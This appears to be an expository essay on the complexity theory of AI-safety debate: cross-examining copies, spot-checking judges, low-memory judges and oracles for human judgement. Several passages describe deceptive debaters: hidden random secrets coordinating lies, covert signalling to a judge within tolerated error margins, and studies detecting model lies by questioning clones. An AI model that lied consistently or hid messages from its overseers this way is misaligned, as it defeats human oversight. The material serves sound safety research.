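Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The halving debate fails when the computer's state is too long to write out, because Alice can then only describe the halfway state loosely, and exponentially many precise states may fit her description. Some of them make the first half of the run correct and others the second half, so Bob cannot show that the error is in either half.

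Copies solve this because Alice no longer has to write anything out. Suppose she claims that a logical formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables has a satisfying assignment. The formula is made up of clauses, which are conditions on three variables each, such as "x₅ or not x₉ or x₁₂". It is too long for anyone to read, but a short program produces any clause from its number. Every problem in NEXP can be translated into the question of whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment.

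1. The organisers save Alice before the debate begins.
2. Bob names one clause.
3. The judge asks ten fresh copies of Alice for the value of the clause's first variable, ten others for the second and ten others for the third. Each copy hears one question, and none learns which clause Bob named.
4. Alice wins if the ten copies agree about each variable and the three values satisfy the clause.

If the claim is true, the copies can all answer from the same satisfying assignment without communicating. For instance, each can work out which satisfying assignment comes first in alphabetical order. Alice then wins no matter which clause Bob names.

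Suppose the claim is false and the copies answer by a fixed rule. A copy's answer about x₅ can depend only on that question, so the answers to all possible questions make up one complete assignment. No assignment satisfies the formula, so this one violates at least one clause. Bob names that clause, and the judge sees the three values that break it, out of the assignment's 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

The copies might also toss coins. If each answered "true" half the time, three single answers would satisfy a clause with probability 7/8, which is why the judge asks ten copies instead of one. Barnes and colleagues handle random answers by considering, for each variable, the answer that a copy is more likely to give. These answers again form an assignment, and Bob names a clause that it violates. Alice passes only if all ten copies give the less likely answer for at least one variable in the clause. The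 chance of this is at most 1 in 1,024 for each variable, so at most 3 in 1,024 for all three.

If the judge can question only Alice's copies, the debate cannot decide problems outside NEXP. A table of Alice's answers to every possible question, or of their rounded probabilities if she tosses coins, would be an exponentially long written proof that a computer could check in exponential time by trying all of Bob's moves against it. If the judge can also question Bob's copies, the same method with the roles exchanged settles claims that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

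### What the coin contributes

The judge in this protocol tosses no coins, but the older protocol for NEXP depends on them. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP by questioning two provers who cooperate but cannot talk to each other during the questioning. Theorists write this as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs.

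The two provers are like suspects who agree on an alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms. If they can predict every question, they can prepare all their answers together, and the verifier can decide only problems in NP, as with a single prover.

The verifier could pick a random clause, ask the first prover for the values of its three variables, and ask the second for the value of one of them, chosen at random, without naming the clause. The second prover's answers form an assignment, which violates some clause if the claim is false. If the verifier picks that clause, the first prover must contradict the second about at least one variable to satisfy it. For a formula with m clauses, the verifier therefore detects a false claim with probability at least 1/(3m), a guarantee too weak to be useful when m is 2¹⁰⁰. Babai, Fortnow and Lund therefore used polynomials to spread the error across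 many possible questions, as in the sum-check protocol.

Bob goes straight to the violated clause, so he needs neither the random choice nor the polynomials. His questions may even be predictable. If Alice knows that he will ask about clause 17, she can prepare values that satisfy it, but her assignment will then violate another clause and he will ask about that one. The protection comes from the copies' ignorance of one another. It still works when the formula contains questions for human judgement, whereas the proof with polynomials does not.

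But this argument works only if Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same system, so that each knows what the other knows. Suppose Alice tosses coins before the organisers save her, so that all her copies remember the result but Bob never sees it. Take a chain of 1,001 statements that cannot all be true: x₁ is true, x₁ implies x₂, x₂ implies x₃, and so on up to x₁₀₀₀, which is false. Alice secretly picks a random number from 0 to 1,000, and her copies call that many variables true, starting from x₁, and the rest false. This breaks exactly one of the 1,001 statements. Her copies never contradict each other, and Bob has a 1 in 1,001 chance of naming the broken statement.

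So a liar's coin tosses can do harm even in a game where the judge doesn't need to toss coins. Bob can prevent the harm here by privately questioning further copies before he names a statement. Ten questions are enough, since he can use each answer to narrow the switch from true to false to one half of the remaining chain. With other formulas he has no such shortcut and might have to ask about every variable, which only a debater with unlimited computing power can do. If he can't ask that many questions, he needs to ask random ones, and the formula must be encoded so that random questions work, as in MIP. In practice, the same problem could arise with a language model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad. It could choose a secret there, and every copy saved afterwards would have it.

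If Alice's copies share no secret, they struggle to coordinate their answers without becoming predictable. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they play different moves. If a team always plays rock, its opponents foresee this and play paper. If teammates choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium and might therefore make training unstable. In the debate about the formula, this problem arises only when Alice's claim is false, because an honest Alice with a satisfying assignment has no reason to hide it.

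### Players who forget

Game theorists had studied something similar to the saved copy. Feigenbaum and colleagues let players in a refereed game forget their earlier questions and answers. The judge can decide exactly the problems in NEXP if only Alice forgets, and exactly those in coNEXP, which is NEXP with "yes" and "no" swapped, if only Bob forgets. If both forget, the upper and lower bounds on the judge's power almost match. According to Feigenbaum, the results for one forgetful player are the same with or without a fixed gap between the chances of winning with a true claim and with a false one.

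A judge learns more from a player without memory, because that player has to treat a question about x₅ the same way whether it follows a question about x₉ or one about x₁₂. A player with memory can give a different answer in each case.

The one remaining difference between a forgetful player and the copies is that the player may choose a complete plan at random before the game and keep to it, like the Alice with the secret number. Bob does not see which plan it chose, so naming the worst clause is no longer safe. Instead, the forgetful Alice can play both provers of MIP in turn while Bob draws the questions at random. If her claim is false, Bob is the honest side and has every reason to draw them fairly, so the judge again needs no coins. The game does need random questions again, however, because Bob can no longer foresee Alice's answers.

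### Questioning copies of language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to language models, usually to detect deception outside debate. *Lying to Win* (2026) comes closest to using separate copies. It uses a guessing game in which the model is supposed to have one object in mind and answers questions about its attributes until only three to five objects still fit. The experimenters then clone the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and instructions, into one thread per remaining object, and in each thread ask whether a different object is the right one. A faithful model says yes in exactly one thread. If the model says no in all of them, the experimenters count this as deception.

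The threads in this design cover every remaining object, so the questions are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. This is feasible with five candidates but not with 2¹⁰⁰. *Lying to Win* attributes differences between the threads to the model's choice rather than to chance, which seems too strong. Suppose a model never settled on an object, and each clone says yes to its candidate with probability 1/4, independently of the others. With four candidates, there is a 32% chance that all the clones say no. Such a model has broken the rules of the game, but it is not hiding an object. The test is more convincing if the cloned reasoning already names an object.

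*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) generates its questions by rule. The model first answers a long question about paths through a network with a missing link, then a shorter one that depends on the same link. A contradiction between the two answers suggests that the model knew the fact and misreported it, though an honest model may also get the long question wrong because it is harder. A second score therefore records whether the errors lean towards inventing paths or towards denying them, since confusion alone is less likely to produce such a lean.

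Random questions appear in this literature too, but in a weak form. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's explanations and its other answers. It describes earlier methods that inserted random adjectives and adverbs into existing questions, changed demographic details, or had a second model write questions meant to produce a contradiction. *Cross-Examiner* keeps the second model and adds symbolic rules to improve its questions. The second model's role is the closest to Bob's. A random adjective resembles the coin in the halving debate, because nothing steers it towards the false part of the account.

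Many tests described as follow-up questioning do not use separate copies of the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) builds a collection of honest and deceptive conversations for training and testing detectors that read a model's internal activity. It adds thirteen kinds of follow-up question. Of these questions, 49% are fixed text, such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?", and another model wrote the other 51% after seeing the conversation. One kind puts up to three unrelated exchanges before the question. But the follow-up still continues the same conversation, so a model that lied can read its earlier lie and stick to it. This provides little evidence about what separate copies would reveal, although it suits the study's purpose.

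### Consistent lies and honest contradictions

In the debate about the formula, a liar whose copies all agree can still be caught, because every consistent assignment breaks a clause that the judge can check. Ordinary falsehoods often break nothing the judge can check. If all copies report that a thermometer read 40 degrees and nobody else saw it, Bob has no clause to name. Copies also share their training, so a mistake that the model learned from its data will appear in all of them, and their agreement is not independent evidence. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adds that checks on final answers miss cases where a model reaches a correct-looking answer by flawed or deceptive reasoning.

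A debater can pass cross-examination and still distort her answers slightly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debate with cross-examination in which Alice states, step by step, how likely a person would be to say yes to a question. The judge can only estimate these probabilities by sampling people's answers, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. In the simplest case, where the final result is no more sensitive than the individual answers, the margin is 1/600. Alice can adjust her figures within this margin to send the judge information about an unrelated matter, with little risk of losing. Each figure carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner also look for errors that persist over a series of rounds, which reduces the amount of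 information Alice can send but doesn't eliminate it.

The opposite failure is an honest debater who contradicts itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently without any intent to deceive. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' proposal pointed out that someone could provoke this deliberately by asking a question so obscure that two honest players would probably disagree. The problem is worse when Bob can ask ten times and quote one answer. If an honest copy slips 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of slipping at least once in ten answers, and Bob will quote that answer.

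A coin would help the judge here. If the judge picked the quoted answer at random from the ten, the slip would appear only 5% of the time, while a liar whose copies were evenly split would still contradict itself in about half of all random pairs. The judge could get the same benefit without a coin, but would have to read all ten answers.

Another commenter worried that copies might answer "yes" to everything and so never disagree. The commenter suggested reversing some questions at random, so that one copy is asked "Is it a dog?" and another "Is it not a dog?". Bob doesn't need a coin for this, because he can choose which copy gets which version, and neither copy sees the other's question.

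All of this assumes that Bob can find the broken clause. In *Debate update*, their December 2020 sequel, Barnes and Christiano concede that the NEXP result needs debaters with unlimited computing power. They write that with debaters limited to polynomial time, one can trust essentially only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the reader of the written proof may toss coins. Prover-estimator debate copes better with flaws that neither side can find, but it drops the exchange of counterarguments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether one can restore counterarguments and cross-examination without losing that advantage, and whether techniques from multi-prover proofs would help.

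## Judges who read or remember very little

A judge whose only limit is polynomial time gains little from coins unless it can ask secret questions. But such a judge can read and remember every word of a very long debate, which no person can do. Coins help much more when the judge can read or remember only a little.

### Spot checks on a debate

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a busy voter who catches only a few seconds of a debate between two candidates. They prove that a few random snippets are enough to work out who won, if the candidates debate in the right format. In their model the judge reads the whole question, tosses its coins after the debate, and then reads only the bits of the transcript that the coins select. To decide every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs O(log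 n) coins, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, and a constant number of bits, meaning a number that doesn't grow with the length of the question. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so the logarithm of a million is about 20.)

In one format, Alice and Bob take turns setting the variables of a formula, which is a list of conditions on three variables each. Alice wins if all the conditions hold. If only one in a million is broken, a judge who reads a few will almost certainly miss it. Condon and colleagues show how to translate every problem in PSPACE into a game where Alice can make every condition hold if the claim is true, and Bob can break at least a fixed fraction of them if it is false. The judge picks conditions at random and reads their variables. If the fraction were 1%, then 300 random conditions would include a broken one about 95% of the time, and the judge would have read at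 most 900 bits, however long the debate was.

Without coins, the same judge could decide only problems in P. If it always reads the same ten places, only those ten bits affect the verdict, and a computer can find the winner by trying all 1,024 combinations.

### Spreading a lie across the transcript

A judge cannot sample most debates like this. Suppose Alice wins if an even number of variables are 1. Changing any single variable changes the winner, so a judge who reads a few variables out of a thousand learns nothing about who won. Spot checks work on debates that Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* calls stable, in which Bob can refute a false claim so thoroughly that a fixed fraction of the transcript would have to change before Alice won.

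Condon and colleagues get a similar property in two steps. They first design a debate in which the judge reads a few whole turns. Each turn then has to restate the game so far, and a liar may misstate it. With 100 variables, the debate goes like this:

1. On each turn, a debater writes down a record of the game and adds a move. If the opponent has changed its story about earlier moves, the record branches. It keeps the debater's replies to the old version and adds a reply to the new one.
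2. After the last turn, the judge reads each debater's final record. A debater whose record contains two different moves of its own in the same position loses at once. Otherwise the two records have exactly one line of play in common.
3. If this line sets all 100 variables, the judge evaluates the formula.
4. If the line stops earlier, the judge picks one of Alice's earlier turns at random and reads it together with Bob's turn just before it. Alice loses if her earlier record contains anything that is missing from her final one. If hers is in order, Bob loses if his is not. If both are in order, Alice wins only if she had taken up Bob's latest move.

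Suppose Alice's claim is false. If the common line reaches the end, Bob's moves make the formula false and she loses, so she has to stall. But each of her turns that would pass the check in step 4 lengthens the common line, and this can happen at most 99 times before the line is complete. In a debate of 1,983 turns, the judge chooses among 990 of her turns, so stalling works at most 10% of the time. If her claim is true, she can always pass the check.

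Condon and colleagues use the 1992 PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem to get from whole turns to single bits. The theorem shows how to rewrite any NP proof so that a verifier with O(log n) coins can check it by reading a constant number of bits, and will reject a false claim at least half the time. The debaters write their records in an error-correcting code, in which the encodings of different messages differ in many places. After the last turn, Alice adds one such proof for each possible sequence of the judge's coin tosses, to show that the judge would declare her the winner with those tosses. For 20 coins, she adds about a million proofs. The judge then tosses the coins and checks a few bits of the corresponding proof. If Bob has garbled his own records, Alice may prove that instead.

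Restating makes the debate very long. Drucker avoids the restating by using codes designed for conversations over noisy lines. If an ordinary judge could reach its verdict with a circuit of s gates, Drucker's debate is about s bits long, apart from factors of log s, and its judge needs only slightly more than log s coins. If much fewer were enough, say 0.9 log s, there would be an algorithm for quantified formulas far faster than theorists expect.

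In a follow-up, Condon and colleagues showed that the judge still needs to read only a constant number of bits if coin tosses determine Bob's moves.

### Letting Bob point

A judge without coins can also decide after reading very little if Bob says where to look. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures this by a problem's debate query complexity, the smallest total number of bits that a judge without coins must read from the question and the transcript to decide the problem correctly. The judge may choose each bit based on the bits already read.

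The basic method is pointing. Suppose the question consists of the eight bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, and Alice claims that an odd number of them are 1, when in fact four are. A circuit of seven gates can check her claim. Each gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Alice has to write down every gate's output, and the last output must be 1 to match her claim.

| Gate | Takes its two bits from | Correct value | Alice writes |
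|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Question bits 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Question bits 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Question bits 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Gates 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Gates 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 |

Gate 7 follows from what Alice wrote for gates 5 and 6, so Bob gains nothing by naming it. He names gate 6 instead, using three bits to give its number. The judge reads these three bits, Alice's value for gate 6, and her values for gates 3 and 4. Since 0 and 1 differ, gate 6 should give 1, so Alice's value is wrong and Bob wins after six queries.

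Alice could have put her mistake elsewhere, but she could not have avoided making one, because if every gate's value followed from its inputs, the last gate would give the correct answer. If her claim were true, she could write the correct values, and Bob would find no mistake to name.

For any circuit with s gates, the judge needs about log s queries to read a gate's number and three more to check that gate. For the same question about a million bits, the total is 23 queries.

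*Debate is efficient with your time* also describes a second method, in which the debaters walk down the circuit from the last gate to a single bit of the question. It takes one query per layer of gates, plus one at the end. This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit with n² gates in n layers takes n + 1 queries, compared with 2 log n + 3 for pointing.

Pointing extends to every problem in PSPACE because the debaters can apply it to the judge's calculation. They first hold an ordinary debate. Then Alice writes out, gate by gate, the calculation that would lead an ordinary judge to rule for her, and Bob names a gate. An ordinary judge's circuit has polynomial size, so naming a gate takes O(log n) bits and the new judge needs only O(log n) queries. Repeating the process doesn't reduce the number of queries further, because the circuit for a judge that makes q queries may have about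 2^q gates, and pointing to one of them again takes about q bits.

With O(log n) queries, judges can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a class slightly larger than PSPACE. The "/poly" means that the judge receives a note of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length and can contain anything, even facts that no program could compute. The class includes this note because debate query complexity counts only queries, so the judge may follow a different rule for each question length. With 20 queries there are only about a million possible sequences of answers, so a table with about a million lines can describe any such rule, and the note can contain the table. The debate doesn't need to be long, since the debaters can skip every turn that the judge would never read.

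*Debate is efficient with your time* estimates that a judge needs around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem, but this leaves out the constant factor hidden in O(log n). If the ordinary judge's circuit has n² gates, the bound is 43 queries, and for n³ gates it is 63. These numbers are all far smaller than a million, but they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that when debaters have limited computing power and human judgement is treated as a black box, the number of queries depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in single steps.

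The judge needs at least log n queries if every bit of the question matters. Each yes-or-no answer leads to one of two next queries, so 19 queries can reach only 524,287 places, and about half the bits of a million-bit question could never affect the verdict. Proving that a particular problem needs noticeably more than log n queries is much harder. A proof that a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 queries would imply that it also needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that *Debate is efficient with your time* cites for any explicit problem is about 5n gates.

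### How many queries coins can save

Coins lower this minimum only slightly. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that a judge who tosses coins and errs with probability at most 1/3 needs at least log n − 3 queries if every bit of the question matters (Theorem 13). For a million bits, the minimum is 17 queries instead of 20.

This is because, for any position in the question, two questions that differ only there and have opposite answers can produce the same transcript. This happens when Alice argues as she honestly would for the question on which she is right, and Bob argues as he honestly would for the other. The judge can tell which of them is lying only by reading the bit at that position.

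Once the coin tosses are fixed, a judge with 16 queries can reach at most 65,535 of the million positions, which is less than an eighth. For at least seven eighths of the positions, the judge therefore gives the same verdict on both questions and is wrong about one of them. Its average error is at least 7/16, which is too high.

A judge without coins needs fewer than log(n + t) + 10 more queries than a judge with coins, where n is the number of bits in the question and t is the number of bits in the debate (Theorem 14). The proof replaces the set of all possible coin sequences with a shorter list. The majority verdict over this list is correct whenever one debater has played honestly. For a million-bit question and a million-bit debate, the list has 24 million sequences. The judge can't go through them all, but Alice can write out the whole calculation, and Bob can point to a mistake in it.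 The judge then needs fewer than 31 extra queries.

The paper concludes that coins bring no improvement for PSPACE, which is true if one ignores constant factors, as theorists usually do. Under the theorem, a judge who needs 20 queries with coins could still need more than twice as many without them.

These bounds are consistent with the result of Condon and colleagues, whose judge reads only a constant number of bits, because that limit applies only to the transcript. Their judge can read the whole question, so it can decide whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s by counting them, without any debate. Debate query complexity also includes bits read from the question, so the same count would take a million queries.

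Coins reduce the judge's reading if only bits of the transcript count. In a pointing debate, the judge has to read about log s bits from Bob to learn where to look. In the debate of Condon and colleagues, the judge's coins determine where to look, so about 20 coin tosses replace about 20 bits from Bob. But the debaters must then spread every lie across the transcript, because a check at a random place would otherwise probably miss it.

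A judge without coins must also be able to choose its next query after reading Bob's directions. If the question alone determined which O(log n) places in the transcript the judge reads, a computer could try every combination of bits at those places in polynomial time, so the judge could decide only problems in P.

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines a randomised judge narrowly. It starts from a debate that a judge without coins can already decide correctly, and the randomised judge uses coins only to reach the same verdict from fewer bits. The debaters toss no coins, and the judge's coins do not affect what they say. This definition covers spot checks but leaves out judges who ask random questions during the debate, whether openly, as in the sum-check protocol, or secretly, as in refereed games. According to the paper, it is unclear how to define other kinds of randomised debate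 that would be convincing and useful. Refereed games are at least a precisely defined alternative, and neither theorem limits what coins could save there.

### Judges with little memory

A judge may have time to hear the whole debate but forget most of it. Demirci and colleagues also study silent judges of this kind, who hear the debate once, from beginning to end. These judges can look back at the question, but only through a single head, a pointer that moves along the question one character at a time.

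Constant memory does not grow with the question. Without a debate, a judge with constant memory can recognise only what theorists call regular languages. It can tell whether the number of 1s is even, for example, but not whether there are as many 1s as 0s, because the running difference may become too large to remember. Logarithmic memory is enough for a few counters. Storing a position in a million-character question takes 20 bits.

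The table shows what these judges can decide when both debaters see everything that the other says.

| Judge's memory | Coins | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Regular languages |
| Constant | A constant number, hidden | P |
| Logarithmic | None | P |
| Logarithmic, with polynomial time | A constant number, hidden | P |
| Logarithmic, with polynomial time | O(log n), hidden | PSPACE |

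The second row is a gain, since P is known to be larger than the class of regular languages. The last row is a gain if P is smaller than PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge with enough memory decides PSPACE without coins, so the coins in that row make up for missing memory.

### Following one head at random

To see how a constant number of coins can help, suppose the question is 1011#1001 and Alice claims that the text before the # is the same as the text after it. A machine with two heads could check this with constant memory by moving one head along each half and comparing the characters. The judge has only one head, so it relies on Alice for the other:

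1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two halves and puts its head at the beginning of that half.
2. Alice reports the characters under both of the machine's heads, one step at a time.
3. The judge checks her reports about the half it is following and takes her word for the other.
4. Alice loses if the judge catches a false report or if she reports two different characters in the same step.

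At the third step the characters are 1 and 0, but Alice has to report two equal characters. One of her reports is therefore false, and the judge catches it half the time. If she could see the coin, she would lie about the half that the judge is not following.

The same method handles every problem in P, because each can be solved by a machine with constant memory and a fixed number of heads if Alice and Bob make some of the machine's choices. For example, the heads can mark a gate in a written-out circuit as the debaters move from the last gate to the first. Bob announces his choices, and Alice announces hers and reports what all the heads read. With four heads, the judge tosses two coins to pick one, and it catches a lie with probability at least 1/4.

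Repetition should make the remaining error as small as one likes, but an undetected lie can make the machine loop forever. The judge then never begins the next round, and it has too little memory to keep track of time. Demirci and colleagues could make the error small only by not counting an endless debate as an error. If it counts, their judge runs a single round and sometimes rejects at random beforehand, which balances the two kinds of error but leaves both large. With four heads the error can reach 15/32, or 47%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

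Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, solved this problem by letting Bob concede a round. Bob sees the question and the whole debate, so he notices when Alice misreports a head, and he concedes at that point. If the judge is following that head, Alice loses the whole debate. If not, the judge starts another round with fresh coins. Alice wins only if she gets through every round.

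Bob can concede a round when he is right without losing the debate. Conceding prevents Alice from using an endless round to avoid detection, and it gives the judge another chance to catch her. If her claim is false, she has to lie in every round, and with four heads she survives each round with probability at most 3/4. Her chance of surviving 17 rounds is below 1%. The judge has then tossed 34 coins, and would toss no more for a question of a billion characters. If her claim is true, she can report honestly and win every round, whatever Bob does.

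This works only if the machine stops by itself when nobody lies. Gezer therefore doubles the number of heads and uses the extra ones as a timer that stops the machine after polynomially many steps. A false report can also disrupt the timer, so Bob must still be able to concede.

The judge may still run forever if Alice lies and Bob fails to concede. Gezer leaves open whether one can rule this out for every pair of debaters. The method also does not carry over directly to debates where Bob may hide some of his choices from Alice. Only Bob would then know where the heads are, so he would have to report what they read, and he could not be expected to expose his own lies.

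Even with logarithmic memory, a judge who tosses only a constant number of coins cannot decide problems outside P. For example, a judge who tosses three coins is equivalent to eight judges without coins who listen to the same debate and vote. Together these eight still need only logarithmic memory, so they can decide only problems in P.

### Comparing two accounts by fingerprint

With O(log n) coins, a judge with logarithmic memory can decide every problem in PSPACE. Demirci and colleagues again use the game in which Alice and Bob set the variables of a formula. The difficulty is that the judge cannot remember a thousand values until it is time to evaluate the formula. The debaters therefore go through the values twice:

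1. In the first pass they set the variables in the order of the game. Whoever sets a variable states its value once for every place where it occurs in the formula. The judge checks that these statements agree, for which it has to remember only one variable at a time.
2. In the second pass they repeat the same statements in the order in which the variables occur in the formula. The judge evaluates one condition at a time.
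3. The judge checks that the apparent winner made the same statements in both passes. If not, the other debater wins.

For step 3, the judge computes a fingerprint of the statements in each pass. It treats each statement as a number, adds a secret random number to it, multiplies the results, and keeps only the remainder after division by a secret random prime. The order of the statements doesn't affect the product, so an honest debater gets the same fingerprint in both passes.

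For example, let the statements be 3, 8 and 12, the secret number 5 and the prime 101. Adding 5 to each statement and multiplying the results gives 8 × 13 × 17 = 1,768, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 101. If a debater changes the 8 to a 9 in the second pass, the product is 8 × 14 × 17 = 1,904, which leaves 86, so the judge notices the change. The judge stores only the running products, the secret number and the prime. The prime has to be large enough that different collections of statements rarely get the same fingerprint, but it still fits in O(log n) bits.

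The coin tosses must stay hidden here, because a debater who knew the secret number and the prime could look for changes that leave the fingerprint the same. In the example, replacing 3 and 8 with 0 and 36 gives 5 × 41 × 17 = 3,485, which also leaves a remainder of 51.

A judge can spot-check a written transcript after the debate is over, but a judge who hears everything only once must choose the prime before the first pass and keep it secret until the end. Demirci and colleagues cite Condon's earlier result that judges with logarithmic memory can decide only problems in NP if both debaters see the coins. So if NP is smaller than PSPACE, hiding the coins gives a judge with little memory more power, but it does not do this for a silent judge whose only limit is time.

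A debater can supply the hidden coins instead of the judge. Demirci and colleagues prove that a judge with logarithmic memory and polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE without tossing any coins if Bob can send it messages that Alice does not see. The debate imitates an interactive proof in which the verifier has little memory, keeps its coins hidden and never rejects a true claim. Alice plays the prover. Bob privately gives the judge bits to use as the verifier's coins and announces the verifier's questions to Alice. If he announces the wrong question, the judge notices and he loses. If Alice's claim is true, she can answer successfully whichever bits he picks. If it is false, Bob wants her to fail, and he can keep her chance of success as small as in the original proof by choosing the bits with fair coin tosses.

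## When the verdict rests on human judgement

A program can decide a debate by doing arithmetic, but a human judge often has to answer a question like "Is this clause fair to the tenant?", and nobody can write down the rule people use to answer such questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts long legal contracts. Whether a draft is good depends on what a person thinks of its passages, but having someone read every passage to produce one training label would cost far too much.

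Theorists model the person as an oracle. Each question counts as one step, and the answer comes without reasons. The rest of the calculation can still be an ordinary program, for example one that queries the oracle about each passage in turn and counts the favourable answers.

### What it means to relativise

A theorem relativises if it stays true no matter which oracle all parties are given, as long as they get the same one. Fortnow explains in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* how theorists came to care about this. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which the two differ. A proof that relativises would give the same answer with both oracles, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP. Nearly all proofs known at the time relativised, and many theorists took conflicting oracles as a sign that a problem was out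 of reach.

Interactive proofs were the main exception. In 1986 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle with which some problems in coNP have no interactive proof. (coNP is NP with "yes" and "no" swapped, and includes the question of whether a formula has no satisfying assignment.) They conjectured the same was true without an oracle. Three years later Fortnow helped disprove this by co-inventing the sum-check protocol.

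As with refereed games, the comparison between debate and PSPACE is fair only if questions to the oracle are limited to polynomial length. When the oracle is a person, this limit excludes no useful questions, because people can't answer a question too long to read in a lifetime.

### Where sum-check gets stuck

Suppose a contract has two optional clauses. Let x₁ be 1 if the contract includes the first clause and 0 if it doesn't, and define x₂ the same way for the second. A person finds every version fair except the one with both clauses, and a prover claims that three of the four versions are fair.

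In the sum-check protocol, the verifier gives the variables random values such as 7. To finish the check, it then needs the person's verdict on a contract with x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 1, but no such contract exists. When the verifier could see how a formula was built, it could put 7 into the corresponding polynomial, but it has no formula for a person's judgement from which to build one.

The polynomial 1 − x₁x₂ matches the person's four verdicts, and its value at (7, 1) is −6. The verifier can also compute this value from real verdicts, as −6 times the verdict on (0, 1) plus 7 times the verdict on (1, 1), so two questions to the person are enough here. But with 100 optional clauses, each value that the verifier needs after 99 random challenges is a weighted sum of 2⁹⁹ verdicts. A prover with unlimited computing power can add them up, but the verifier cannot check the total.

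### One answer among a billion

Another method might still have worked where sum-check fails. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, ruled this out for almost all oracles. They consider a random oracle, for which a coin toss has fixed the answer to every question in advance, and ask whether the number of n-bit strings with the answer "yes" is odd. A computer with polynomial memory can decide this by going through the strings one at a time. A verifier with a single prover cannot:

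1. Let n be 30, so that there are about a billion strings, and suppose the verifier has time to ask the oracle about a million of them. There is then some string that it asks about with a probability below 1 in 1,000.
2. Suppose the number of "yes" answers is odd, and the honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3.
3. Now change the oracle's answer for that one string. The number becomes even, so the verifier should reject the claim.
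4. A lying prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change. The verifier notices a difference only if it asks about that string, so it still accepts with a probability above 66%.

The verifier is therefore wrong with at least one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues pair up oracles in this way to show that any given verifier fails with at least a third of them for every large enough n. The probability that it is right for every n is zero. So with almost every oracle, a verifier with one prover can check fewer problems than a computer with polynomial memory can solve.

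The same paper shows that even some problems in coNP are out of reach. A typical claim of this kind is that something has no exceptions, for example that a person would object to none of the billion versions of a contract with 30 optional clauses. A single objectionable version makes the claim false, and the verifier will almost certainly never ask about it. (With a random oracle, half of all versions would be objectionable. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the strings into blocks and consider the claim that no block consists entirely of "yes" answers, which is true for about 37% of oracles.)

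### Why debate is unaffected

Two debaters can settle either kind of claim with a single question to the person. If Alice claims that no version of the contract is objectionable, Bob names one that is, and the judge asks the person about it. If she claims that the number of fair versions is odd, she states the number, and the debaters halve the range as they did when counting primes. After 30 rounds one version is left, and the judge asks the person about it.

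The proof for the rest of PSPACE also works unchanged. The debaters still take turns choosing zeros and ones, and the judge evaluates the formula at those values. Any question the formula contains for the person is about a real case. In the halving debate, the last disputed step may be that the computer asked the person a question and received a certain answer. The judge checks this step by asking the person the same question.

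The single-prover theorem fails because an oracle makes the polynomials in sum-check unusable, not because of the coins. Chang and colleagues show that the halving game still works with every oracle when a coin replaces Bob. Single-prover proofs therefore reach PSPACE with every oracle, if any difference between the chances of accepting true and false claims counts, however small. Sum-check needs the polynomials to make that difference large.

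The same thing happens one level higher, with NEXP. Chang and colleagues report that the theorem about two separately questioned provers fails with almost every oracle, but cross-examining a debater's copies needs no polynomials and still works. The class names in the table's last column refer to computers that can also consult the oracle.

| Parties | Without an oracle | With a random oracle |
|---|---|---|
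| One prover, verifier with coins | PSPACE | Less than PSPACE |
| One prover, verifier with coins, no fixed gap between true and false claims | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Two debaters, judge without coins | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Two separate provers who cooperate, verifier with coins | NEXP | Less than NEXP |
| Separate copies of a debater and an opponent, judge without coins | NEXP | NEXP |

### How well the model fits people

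Irving and others at AISI have turned this into a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Irving has not defined exactly which results count as non-relativising, and he would welcome an exception, because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule is meant only for verifiers that rely on something like a person. If a program can check the answer, one can use other methods, such as training a model to give an interactive proof along with each answer. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because the oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not of what the AI systems can work out.

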